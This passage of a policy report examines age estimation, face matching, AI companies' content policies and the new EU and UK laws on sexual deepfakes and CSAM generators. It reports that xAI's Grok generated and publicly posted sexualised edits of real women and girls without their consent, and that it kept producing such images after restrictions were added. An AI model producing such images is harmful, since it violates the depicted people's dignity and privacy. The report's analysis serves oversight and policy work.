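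Even if the actors agreed to every scene and signed releases, their consent is no defence for a viewer who keeps the film, because the offence depends on what the image portrays. The offence is an appearance rule about consent, much as the law on pseudo-photographs is an appearance rule about age. The reasons for it have to concern viewers or public morals, since performers who consented were not wronged.

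The actors' real consent matters only when someone who took part in the act can prove that what the image portrays as non-consensual was in fact consensual, and so avoid conviction. The participant defence in section 107 works much the same way.

A jury must also decide whether an image portrays a lack of consent. Some images leave no doubt, but consensual bondage can look like assault to a viewer who doesn't know what the participants agreed beforehand. A generated scene can be just as ambiguous. Possessing one can be a crime if the figures look real, and the participants' defence is unavailable because no participant exists who could prove consent.

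## How age estimators and face matchers make mistakes

Most of the rules described so far depend on judging from a picture how old a person is or who she is. A court can leave that to a jury, but a company that generates millions of images needs software. An age estimator takes one face and returns an age. A face matcher takes two faces and returns a score for how similar they are. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, point out that developers train estimators on photographs labelled with a known age, and matchers on pairs of photographs labelled with an identity. An estimator can therefore judge a stranger's age, while a matcher can't identify anybody whose picture is not on file.

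### From a face to a decision

Websites that have to keep children out use age estimators to check their visitors. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) breaks the process into four steps. Software first finds the face in the picture, then checks that a live person is in front of the camera rather than a printed photograph or a replayed video. A neural network then estimates an age from the pixels, and the service compares that age with a cut-off.

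A company that uses an age estimator to check generated pictures has to drop the test for a live person, because no generated picture should pass it. The company then runs the estimator on images that age-checking services try to screen out.

Age estimation software may return an age, such as 36.4, or only a yes or no to whether the person is over 25. NIST tests both. Hanaoka and colleagues found that software built only to give the yes-or-no answer did no better than software that estimated an age first. According to Rijo, five of the six developers in NIST's first round just ran their estimator and compared the result with the threshold. OpenAI's upload classifier sorts people into adults and children without reporting an age, so it also needs a cutoff.

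NIST has since added a third test, in which the software also gets an earlier photograph of the same person and their age when it was taken. This might help with a real performer, but it can't be used for an invented person, who has no earlier photograph.

Because age estimates are imprecise, services usually set the cut-off above the legal age. This higher cut-off, called the challenge age, is commonly 25 for a legal limit of 18. A website visitor with an estimated age of 24 then has to show a document or a credit card, which takes a minute or two. The person in a generated picture can't do this, so applying a challenge age to pictures blocks some pictures of adults outright, unless the service has another way to establish the facts.

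NIST counts a 17-year-old who gets through as a false positive. In a picture filter built on the same software, the equivalent error is allowing a prohibited picture. Content moderators tend to call a picture "positive" when the filter flags it, so their false positive is a picture wrongly blocked. A claim that a filter has "a low false positive rate" could therefore refer to either error.

### NIST's results

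NIST runs its evaluation on about 11 million photographs that US agencies took in the course of their work. There are four sets:

- visa photographs from US consular offices in Mexico;
- mugshots taken after arrests in the United States;
- application photographs from interviews at US immigration offices, with a plain background and no glasses;
- webcam pictures of travellers at the US border, often badly lit or at an angle.

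Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers. NIST has each person's date of birth and the date of the picture, so it can score every age estimate.

The usual measure of an age estimator's accuracy is mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age, ignoring direction. An estimator that is three years too high for one person and three years too low for the next has a mean absolute error of three years, not zero. NIST (2026) also reports false positive rates for a particular age and cut-off, such as the share of 16-year-olds whom the software estimates to be 25 or older. These rates are more useful for judging a prohibition. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that mean absolute error is the wrong measure for age checks because it does not show how many estimates are far too high.

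In the first round, published in May 2024, six algorithms had mean absolute errors of 2.3 to 5.1 years for people aged 18 to 24, depending on the algorithm and the photographs. At a challenge age of 25, the best algorithm passed 4.7% of 17-year-olds on the application photographs and the worst passed 35.3%. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* (2024) reported a range of 13% to 33% on the border pictures. Hanaoka and colleagues also found that the software generally did worse on webcam pictures than on office pictures of the same people.

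Software has improved since then. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate on the application photographs at a challenge age of 25 was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, in the results of 15 May 2026. The German company Dermalog submitted the algorithm with that rate. The lowest rate two years earlier was 4.7%, so the best software now makes this mistake about a third as often.

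Average error has fallen more slowly. In NIST's tests on the same visa photographs, the best mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. Later in 2024, a new algorithm from Idemia had an average error of just under 2.8 years on both the application and the border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*.

No algorithm is best at everything. In *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, Singal (2026) reported in September that the rankings change with the ages that matter most, the people in the photographs, the resolution and the cut-off. A company choosing software for a picture filter therefore learns little from which algorithm ranks first, unless its pictures resemble the ones NIST used. Error rates also differ by sex and region of birth.

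One of NIST's smaller tests shows how unstable age estimates can be. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself in the same pose nearly every day since 2000. NIST bought 1,991 of the pictures and ran the six algorithms from the first round on them. All six overestimated his age, typically by around five years, and rarely underestimated it. The estimates also jumped from one day to the next. Hanaoka and colleagues could not explain either result. They suggest that something about his appearance may lead the algorithms to overestimate his age, or that the algorithms may respond to parts of the picture outside the face.

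Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's biometric testing, was nonetheless fairly positive about the first results, telling a conference in 2024 that age estimation is potentially as effective as checking the date of birth on an identity document. That may be right for a shop or a website, where a doubtful case leads to a second check, but it is much less reassuring for a picture filter, which has only the estimate.

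### An illustrative threshold

A simple model shows how the cut-off affects who gets misjudged. Suppose a hypothetical estimator's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 years. Its estimates are neither too high nor too low on average, and about two-thirds of them fall within three years of the true age. Its mean absolute error is 2.4 years, close to the best result in NIST's first round.

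At a cut-off of 18, a person who is exactly 17 passes if the estimate is at least one year too high. One year is a third of a standard deviation, so under a normal distribution this happens about 37% of the time. A 20-year-old fails if the estimate is more than two years too low, which happens about 25% of the time. The same calculation for other ages gives the following results.

| True age | Cut-off 18 | Cut-off 25 |
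|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16% wrongly allowed | 0.04% wrongly allowed |
| 17 | 37% wrongly allowed | 0.4% wrongly allowed |
| 20 | 25% wrongly blocked | 95% wrongly blocked |
| 25 | 1% wrongly blocked | 50% wrongly blocked |
| 30 | Almost none wrongly blocked | 5% wrongly blocked |

Raising the cut-off to 25 blocks almost every 17-year-old, but also almost every 20-year-old. The estimator's accuracy stays the same, so wrongly passing fewer minors means wrongly blocking more adults.

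In NIST's first-round results for the application photographs, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth, the software placed many more young people above the cut-off than the model predicts.

| True age | Estimated at 25 or more, in the model | NIST 2024, lowest of six | NIST 2024, highest of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 20.0% |
| 17 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 35.3% |
| 20 | 5% | 17.1% | 46.5% |

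A little of the gap arises because NIST's 17-year-olds include people about to turn 18, but even for them the model gives only about 1%. The larger reason must be that real errors do not centre on zero for every age and every face. If the model's estimates ran two years too high for some group, 2.3% of that group's 17-year-olds would pass at 25. If they ran five years too high, as the estimates from NIST's algorithms did with Kalina, 16% would pass. Even the 1.7% that Dermalog achieved in 2026 is about four times the model's 0.4%.

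For the same reason, real software blocks fewer 20-year-olds than the model predicts. At a challenge age of 25, the software in the first round would still have blocked most of them, between 54% and 83%, compared with the model's 95%.

NIST also publishes a single, much lower figure for adults wrongly challenged. For one algorithm, from the British company Yoti, it was 8.2% at a challenge age of 25 and 19.9% at 31. But the figure weights every age from 18 to 71 equally, and 50-year-olds are rarely mistaken for minors. Sexual pictures of adults are probably not spread evenly over those ages. If most show people in their twenties, a filter would wrongly block a far larger share than NIST's average.

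Age estimation is no easier when the legal limit is lower. Section 107 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act uses an age limit of 16, so a filter would have to distinguish 15-year-olds from 17-year-olds. Algorithms in NIST's first round had mean absolute errors of 2.5 to 5.2 years for ages 13 to 16. Rijo reports that the British regulator Ofcom has acknowledged that far fewer products can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than can tell adults from under-18s. The software is very accurate with babies, but people can recognize babies without it. On Mexican visa photographs, the best algorithm was off by about four months on average for children under one, compared with three and a half years for 30-year-olds.

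### Pictures with no true age

All of these numbers come from photographs of real people with known birthdays. A generated face has no birthday, so a researcher testing an estimator on generated faces has to choose something else to count as the correct age.

In *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) wrote 12,960 prompts for realistic selfies, covering 212 nationalities and 30 ages from 10 to 78. They gave each prompt to three image generators: Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Epic Realism, a version of Stable Diffusion XL. They then ran two age estimators on the pictures, one public (MiVOLO) and one proprietary (JAM), and compared the results with the ages in the prompts.

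| Generator | Mean gap between prompted and estimated age, MiVOLO | The same, JAM |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Realism | 3.0 years | 3.5 years |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 3.9 years | 3.6 years |
| Flux | 5.3 years | 4.7 years |

These numbers are similar to NIST's, but they measure how well a stated age, the one in the prompt, agrees with one program's estimate of apparent age. If a prompt asks for a 25-year-old and the estimator returns 19, the generator may have produced a face that looks 19, or the estimator may have misjudged a face that looks 25. The gap is the same in both cases, and the study can't show which age a viewer would agree with.

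For prompted ages from 10 to 19, JAM's estimates differed from the prompted age by an average of 1.9 years on Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures and 4.8 years on Flux pictures, so an estimator that seems reliable on one company's pictures may not be on another's. For Flux pictures of people in their twenties, the correlation between prompted and estimated age was only 0.38, which means the prompted age accounted for about 14% of the variation in the estimates. The prompt would therefore give a service little evidence for deciding whether a figure in her early twenties is over 18.

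On Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, JAM estimated 2% to 3% of faces as more than 11 years below the prompted age and another 3% to 5% as more than 11 years above it. MiVOLO made considerably more errors this large. Novikov and colleagues say that the misjudged faces were typically stylised or ambiguous. They also report that JAM's estimates follow true age fairly consistently on real photographs from its commercial use, but that its results on synthetic faces were "substantially more erratic".

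A second study, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), audited eight image generators and used a classifier called FairFace to label the faces they produced by gender, race and broad age group. It puts the classifier's accuracy, averaged over three datasets, at 97% for gender and 90% for race but only 73% for age, and describes this as consistent with its checks on generated faces. Those checks, too, took the correct labels from the prompts. An error rate of about one in four for age is tolerable in an audit that compares thousands of faces, but it would be hard to defend in deciding whether a single picture is illegal.

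Before NIST released its first benchmark, Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark coming soon* reported a warning from NIST staff that AI-generated faces could produce very different results from real ones, even when they look real to the naked eye. For example, an estimator may rely on fine skin texture, which a generator can smooth away without making the face look any younger to a person. The software and a viewer would then disagree about the face's age, and there would be no real age to check either estimate against.

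Drawings are even harder for age estimators. An artist can give an adult character large eyes and a small chin as a matter of style, and an estimator trained on photographs has no way to account for that. It will usually return an age anyway, with no warning that the input was a cartoon.

Some pictures show no usable face, for example because the person has her back to the camera or the frame ends at the neck. NIST records how often each algorithm fails to produce an estimate. In the first round, that rate was at most 0.2% for adults aged 18 to 24, because officials had taken the pictures to show a face. The rate would surely be higher for pictures from an image generator's users. A service then has to decide how to treat pictures without an estimate. Allowing them lets users defeat the filter by cropping out the face, but blocking them also blocks many harmless pictures.

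Even when a face is clear, a facial age estimator leaves out most of what matters legally. The test in English law is the predominant impression conveyed by the whole pseudo-photograph, including the body, and under section 107 sound and accompanying information also count. A company could instead use a general-purpose model that accepts images and text to assess the whole picture, but it would still need a standard for checking the model's answers.

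When a rule is about appearance, the best standard for judging an age estimator is a group of ordinary viewers. A company could show a sample of generated pictures to several hundred people, ask each how old the figure looks, and compare the software's estimates with the spread of answers. This would cost more than taking the age from the prompt, but the company would also learn how many pictures divide viewers so evenly that no answer is really wrong.

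### How well people judge age

People are not obviously better than software at estimating age. Novikov and colleagues cite a comparison in which Amazon's Rekognition estimated age more accurately than people in nine of 12 demographic categories. This result doesn't show how far off either was, and Novikov's team works for a company that uses age estimation commercially. Still, the comparison gives little reason to expect that a human moderator would fix most of the software's mistakes.

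Greater accuracy also doesn't always help enforce an appearance rule, which depends on how old a person looks to a reasonable viewer. If most people would think a 19-year-old adult was 16, an estimate of 19 is correct under a fact rule but a mistake under an appearance rule. Developers train estimators on true ages, so as the software improves, its estimates for people who look unusually young may differ more often from a reasonable viewer's.

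Courts have often turned to doctors in the hope that they can judge age better than jurors. Prosecutors have used them often enough that *Child Protection, Exploitation, and Obscenity*, a collection of articles on bringing such cases, includes one on how to use medical experts effectively.

The San Juan prosecution shows how serious these mistakes can be. The paediatrician who told the jury that she was 100 percent sure had used the Tanner scale, which divides physical development during puberty into five stages. Doctors use it to check whether a patient whose age they already know is developing normally. In 1998 James Tanner, the British paediatrician who devised the scale, and his American colleague Arlan Rosenbloom wrote to the journal *Pediatrics* to object to experts who used it to estimate people's ages in criminal cases. Children reach each stage at widely different ages, and the last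 stage has no upper age limit, so a doctor who identifies the stage correctly can still misjudge the person's age by years.

The actress's age was particularly hard to judge. According to The Federal Lawyer, she was 4 feet 10 inches tall and weighed 79 pounds when she testified at 23, and the title of the DVD drew attention to her youthful face. Producers of this kind of film choose performers because they look young. Judgements of age, including those made by software tested only on passport and visa pictures, are therefore likely to be wrong more often for such films than for a random sample of adults.

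The account comes from one of the defendant's lawyers, but the government dropped the charges after she gave evidence, which it probably would not have done if it had doubted her documents. We can't tell from this case how often medical witnesses are wrong, because a mistake comes to light only if somebody finds the performer, and this one was well known enough to have information about her on Wikipedia and IMDb. The case does show that agreement among observers is weak evidence of age. Five people had judged her to be a minor, but they were all looking at the same features, and the later ones were examining a film that customs officers had already seized. The defence team found her date of birth with its first internet search, and the investigators could have made the same search before charging anyone.

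English courts exclude this kind of medical expert and let jurors judge for themselves. This prevents a guess from seeming more reliable because a doctor made it, but it does not make the guess more accurate.

Neither medical staging nor facial software can determine age precisely in the late teens, where legal age limits fall. This is partly because two people born on the same day can look five years apart, and no amount of training data can reveal an age that a face doesn't show.

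### Matching a face to a name

Face matchers have improved much faster than age estimators. Grother has said that face matchers' error rates fell a hundredfold, from 30% to 0.3%, while the best mean absolute error in age estimation fell by little more than a quarter between 2014 and 2024. The difference makes sense because two photographs of the same person do have something in common for the software to find.

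A face matcher converts each face into a list of numbers and calculates a score for how similar two lists are. If the score is above a threshold, the software reports a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, where the software links two different people, but increases misses, where it fails to link two pictures of the same person. Bad lighting, an odd angle or 20 years of ageing can each lower a true match's score below the threshold.

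The number of comparisons matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a matcher wrongly links two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. If a woman complains about a picture and sends a selfie, the service makes one comparison, and the chance of a false match is one in 100,000. If the service instead searches for the face in a gallery of N people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N, provided the comparisons are independent. That is about 1% for 1,000 people and 63% for 100,000. A search of a million people would produce ten false matches on average, and almost certainly at least one.

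A large search gives the same software more chances to be wrong than a small one, and a bigger gallery is also more likely to contain a sibling or lookalike. A service can compensate with a stricter threshold, but it will then miss more true matches. Singal (2026) reported in October, in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, that NIST now requires developers to meet a minimum standard on one-to-one comparisons before they can enter its tests of large searches.

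The results of a large search are harder to interpret when the face is generated. If a user asks for an invented person and the service compares the output with a gallery of a million real people, it will probably find several who score above the threshold. These matches are all false under an origin test, but some may be correct under a resemblance test. The similarity score can't be used to settle the legal question until someone decides how close a resemblance has to be.

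A service can avoid most accidental matches by comparing pictures against a small list, such as a few thousand public figures or the users who have registered their faces, instead of a gallery of the whole population. This check doesn't protect a private individual who isn't on the list until she finds the picture and complains. The service then only has to compare the picture with her face, and face matchers are best at this kind of one-to-one comparison.

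## What AI companies prohibit and what the law requires of their systems

Most of the laws described so far apply to people who make, share or keep an image. The companies whose software produces these images have mostly followed their own rules. In 2026 the European Union, the UK and Minnesota placed legal duties on these companies, partly in response to what users did with one chatbot the previous winter.

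### Published policies

The large AI companies all prohibit sexual images of children and restrict sexual images of real people. They often revise the wording of their policies, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Policy | Minors | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies, October 2025 | CSAM, "whether or not any portion is AI generated", and underage sexual roleplay | Intimate content without consent; a likeness used without consent in a way that could confuse people |
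| Google, generative AI prohibited use policy, December 2024 | Content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation | Intimate imagery without consent; most pornography of anyone |
| Anthropic, usage policy, September 2025 | Sexualising anyone under 18, including in fiction and roleplay | Sexually explicit content of anyone |
| xAI, acceptable use policy, January 2025 | "Sexualization or exploitation of children" | Showing people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner" |
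| Meta, community standards, 2025 | Sexual exploitation of real minors and of "non-real depictions with a human likeness" | Intimate imagery without consent, inferred from evidence outside the image |
| Stability AI, acceptable use policy, July 2025 | CSAM | Sexually explicit content of anyone |

Most clauses on real people are fact-based. OpenAI, Google and Meta make consent the deciding fact. xAI's clause depends on identity and does not mention consent, so read literally, it bars a woman from making pornography of herself. The clause covers only pornography, a limit that mattered a great deal in the winter of 2025.

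Anthropic and Stability AI avoid most questions about age and consent by banning all explicit content. Such a ban is easy to state and fairly easy to enforce, though it also means refusing lawful adult material. But people can run Stability AI's Stable Diffusion models at home, where the company cannot see who ignores the ban in its terms.

The clauses on minors are less precise, because they prohibit sexual content about a minor without explaining how to decide whether an invented figure is one. Anthropic's ban on sexualising minors in fiction has to rely largely on stated age, because a character in a story has only the age and appearance that the text provides. Meta's clause explicitly covers invented figures but doesn't specify how young they have to look. A user could not tell from any of the clauses in the table whether the ban covers a figure who looks 16 in a picture captioned "aged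 25". OpenAI came closest to answering this in a system card, where it disclosed that its upload classifier treats borderline cases as children.

### What companies disclose about mistakes

The headline error rates in OpenAI's system cards combine all kinds of violation, so they do not show separately how often the system misjudged someone's age, failed to recognise a real person, or blocked an adult because she looked young.

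Transparency reports mostly count actions. OpenAI reported about 75,000 cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. The increase could reflect more users, a new upload feature or a more sensitive filter. The total does not show how many of the reported images were of adults.

### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Users could ask Grok to alter a photograph that a stranger had posted, and Grok would publish the result in a public reply. Within days, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*, users were making realistic sexualised images of real women and girls without their consent, and regulators said that some of the images showed minors.

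xAI's policy already prohibited pornographic likenesses and the sexualisation of children. Many of the edits showed women in bikinis or underwear, which is degrading but may not be pornographic, so the clause on real people arguably did not cover them. The clause on children had no such gap. There the rule was adequate and the system did not enforce it.

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers, which made users easier to trace but did not change what they could make. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the account from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures in places where they were illegal. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity for imaginary adults but not real ones.

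With these changes, xAI adopted a stricter fact-based rule about identity. The rule is easier to apply to uploaded photographs than to pictures generated from text.

Reuters tested the restrictions soon afterwards, using photographs of its own reporters. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests, including some in which the reporters had said that the person pictured did not consent.

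Regulators acted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission began formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. The British and EU laws regulate online platforms, so they suited a chatbot that posted its output on a social network. Ofcom acknowledged that it had more limited powers over standalone chatbots.

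### The estimate of three million images

The most widely quoted figures on the episode are that Grok made three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children. They come from a study that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published on 22 January 2026. (X had sued the group in 2023 over earlier research, and a judge dismissed the case.)

The researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. They used AI software to sort the sample and scaled up the results. About 65% of the sample counted as sexualised, which gives a total of roughly three million images. The estimate for sexualised images of children was 23,338, or about 0.5% of all the images, and is based on only about 100 images in the sample.

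Random sampling gives the larger figure a margin of error of about 1%. The smaller figure's margin is about 20%, because a count of 100 can easily vary by 20 between samples. A range of 19,000 to 28,000 is therefore more realistic than the exact number. Neither margin accounts for mistakes in sorting the pictures.

The count of children relied on apparent age. Many of the pictures were edits of real photographs, but the researchers had no way to find the true ages of the people in them. The software flagged pictures that seemed to show someone under 18, and reviewers kept only those in which the person clearly looked under 18. This requirement should have excluded most young-looking adults, but it would also have excluded many 16- and 17-year-olds. Reviewers would not have seen any minor whom the software had taken for an adult. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too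 high as a count of pictures that met the study's definition of "sexualised".

That definition was broad and included people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses. The 23,000 is therefore not an estimate of images that a court would treat as CSAM. Musk said in January that he knew of no naked underage images from Grok, but the study also counted images without nudity. The researchers did not examine the prompts, so they could not determine how many images were edits made without consent.

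The New York Times separately estimated that about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised images of women. The two estimates differ by more than a million, but even the smaller one would mean more than two such images every second.

### The new bans in the EU AI Act

The EU was already negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its AI Act, when the Grok episode began. Nobody had planned to include a ban on sexual deepfakes, The Next Web reported, but negotiators added one and settled the text in May 2026. The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, and companies had until 2 December to comply.

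The European Union added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the Act, which lists the uses of AI that are banned outright. One covers systems that generate or manipulate intimate material of real people, and the other covers those that generate or manipulate CSAM.

The ban on intimate material combines appearance-based and fact-based conditions. It applies only when realistic-looking output shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, and the person has not consented to that particular generation or manipulation.

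The legislature explained these terms in its recitals, which guide how courts read the law but do not bind them. The text reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* treats a depiction as realistic if it shows the face, voice or body in a credible, real-life manner. It need not match the person's appearance exactly, and the setting can be absurd. A photorealistic nude of a politician on the moon would count as realistic, but a cartoon of her would not.

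The ban probably defines "identifiable" as the EU's data protection law does. Under that definition, a person can be identifiable through a name, location or online identifier as well as a face, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. The ban should therefore cover an image of a body with the face out of frame if the caption names the person. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate, told the outlet that the identifiability requirement still sets a much higher threshold for victims. The ban does not cover an invented person who resembles nobody.

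The consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. Under the recitals, a company that offers a tool intended for this kind of material should distribute it in a way that allows the company to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. The company could do that by asking for a live selfie and comparing it with the uploaded photograph. It would also have to comply with data protection law, and a match would prove the person's identity but not that she had consented without pressure.

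The ban does not cover edits to a picture that is already intimate unless they increase the exposure or change the nature of the sexual activity, so a user can brighten such a picture or replace its background. The recitals also exclude realistic, partially nude depictions that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Many of the Grok images that prompted the ban, those of women in bikinis or underwear, would therefore probably fall outside it. The restriction that X announced in January goes further than the law on this point.

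### Apparent age in the ban on CSAM

For CSAM, the legislature adopted the definition in the European Union's 2011 directive, including its appearance rule. The ban applies regardless of who the figure is or whether anyone consented. A system can therefore break it by generating sexually explicit pictures of invented people who look 16.

The directive lets member states exempt cases in which the person shown was really an adult, but the AI Act does not mention this option. The Act's only express exception is for conduct that has a "without right" defence under national law, such as police work or testing whether a system complies with the ban. If a 22-year-old performer who looks 16 wanted an AI company to generate explicit pictures of her in a country that has used the option, the pictures might be lawful while the system that makes them is prohibited. A court could avoid this result by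 treating the national exemption as a "without right" defence, but the wording does not clearly support that.

The borrowed definition also requires sexually explicit conduct or a depiction of sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. Many pictures that the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted as sexualised images of children would not meet it.

### Purpose-built systems and missing safeguards

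A company that supplies a system (a "provider" in the Act) can break either ban in two ways. It can supply a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material, as the sellers of "nudification" apps do. Or it can supply a general system without adequate protection. In that case an authority must show that:

- the system's design, training or features make the prohibited output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible;
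- users can get that output without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

In early January 2026, Grok would have been a strong case on all three points, at least for edits that exposed intimate parts. Ordinary users with no technical skill repeatedly got the results in public.

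Most cases will be harder, because every large image generator has some safeguards and every safeguard sometimes fails. The article requires measures that "reliably prevent" the output. The recitals are more lenient and allow measures that match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such output. Neither specifies an acceptable failure rate. OpenAI reported that about 1% of adversarial prompts to one model led to an unsafe image. To judge whether that rate is adequate, a regulator would first have to find out how many of those images fell under Article 5.

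Because the standard is tied to the state of the art, it will rise as safeguards improve. A filter that was adequate in 2026 could become inadequate without changing, because competitors have built better ones. This suits a fast-moving technology, but small companies will find it hard to keep up.

Under the recitals, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how a company releases its system, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It is also unclear how much a user must change a model for the modification to count as "significant". If spending a few minutes applying someone else's add-on is enough, developers will rarely be responsible for what happens after release.

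The ban on use applies only to a "deployer" that uses a system for the purpose of making prohibited material. It does not cover accidental output or lawful use of a system with weak safeguards. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional reasons. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is therefore probably outside Article 5. Article 5 does cover the company that supplied the app, and the teenager may still face national criminal law.

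### Enforcement and criticism

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher amount is the maximum for large companies, and the lower is the maximum for small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000, which it might regard as a cost of doing business. Authorities may have to rely more on removing such a service from the market.

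National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. The Commission has powers where a company builds an AI system into a very large online platform, as xAI has done with Grok and X. When the bans took effect, the Commission sent Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta requests for information about the availability of nudification apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. These companies can cut a tool off from its customers even when its developer is anonymous or abroad.

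The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The nine sites had not withdrawn voluntarily despite months of notice, though one day is too soon to judge the law.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on the two bans and will take comments until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore have to comply before they know the Commission's final interpretation of the bans.

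European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, and several other organisations criticised the ban in a joint paper, *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They accept that the harms are severe but argue that the concepts of intimacy and sexual content are too broad. They fear that companies will filter too much, harming sex workers and blocking sexual health information, research and consensual adult expression. They also object that the ban emphasises body parts and whether a person is identifiable, rather than consent, which they see as the real issue for adults.

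The last objection is only partly fair, because lack of consent is an element of the ban, and a company can't ask whether a person consented unless she is identifiable. The concern about filtering is stronger. A general image generator cannot check consent for each upload, so the easiest way to comply is to refuse every realistic nude of a real person, including one that a woman requests of herself. Neither ban requires a company to measure such refusals.

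EDRi and its partners also argued that a company should not be liable just because someone can jailbreak its system (get around its safeguards). During negotiations, one of those partners, AlgorithmWatch, had similarly proposed in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that the law protect companies that take appropriate precautions and do not explicitly facilitate the abuse. The final text largely does so, since a single successful jailbreak does not prove that an output is reproducible or that the safeguards were inadequate. But under the recitals, companies should anticipate foreseeable ways around their safeguards and respond when they learn of new ones.

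EDRi's complaint about procedure is also reasonable. The AI Act already provided for a regular review of its prohibited practices, with time for consultation. Legislators instead used a package meant to simplify the law, which was faster but left less time to test wording such as "reliably prevent".

### The UK offences on image generators

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which contains section 107, also criminalises two kinds of tool. Under section 99, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service. The offence has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years.

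For the offence of making or supplying a generator of purported intimate images, Parliament reused the definition of such an image from the offence of creating one. That definition depends almost entirely on appearance. A tool counts as a generator if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the accused was making or supplying it to create such images, so this test also depends on how the tool appears to others. Calling an app a "fashion editor" does little to protect its developer if the advertisements and default settings suggest that it is meant for creating these images.

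Consent is relevant only to a defence, which requires the accused to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent. This sounds stricter than the EU's "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the developer of a general-purpose system needs the defence only if a reasonable person would think it was supplying the system as a generator of intimate images.

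Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which concerns generators of child sexual abuse images, makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating such images, or to possess or supply one. It defines these images as the photographs and pseudo-photographs covered by the 1978 Act and the non-photographic images covered by the 2009 Act. The offence therefore adopts the predominant-impression test and can apply to a model specialised in drawings of imaginary children. The maximum sentence is five years. The section was not yet in force at the end of July 2026.

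The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that this offence was created because owning a model made to generate CSAM was legal, even though making or sharing the output was not. Offenders make these models by training an ordinary model further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, discovered a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

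Section 72 contains no exemption for AI developers, although the factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". It also lacks the reasonable-person test and the defence of reasonable steps that appear in section 99. Developers have to rely on the words "made or adapted for use for creating" the images, which a court would probably read as referring to a tool's purpose and not just to what it can do. They also have a defence to possession or supply if they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was.

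| Ban on tools | What the output must be | When the tool's maker is liable | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, intimate material | Realistic, of an identifiable person, without consent | The tool is for this purpose, or lacks adequate safeguards | Applies |
| EU, CSAM | Of a child or a person appearing to be one, or a realistic image of a child | The same | Applies |
| UK section 99 | Apparently a photograph or film of a person who appears adult | A reasonable person would think the tool was for this use, unless the maker took all reasonable steps | In force |
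| UK section 72 | A real or apparent photograph of a child, or a prohibited drawing of one | The maker made or adapted the tool for this use | Not in force in July 2026 |

### xAI's challenge in Minnesota

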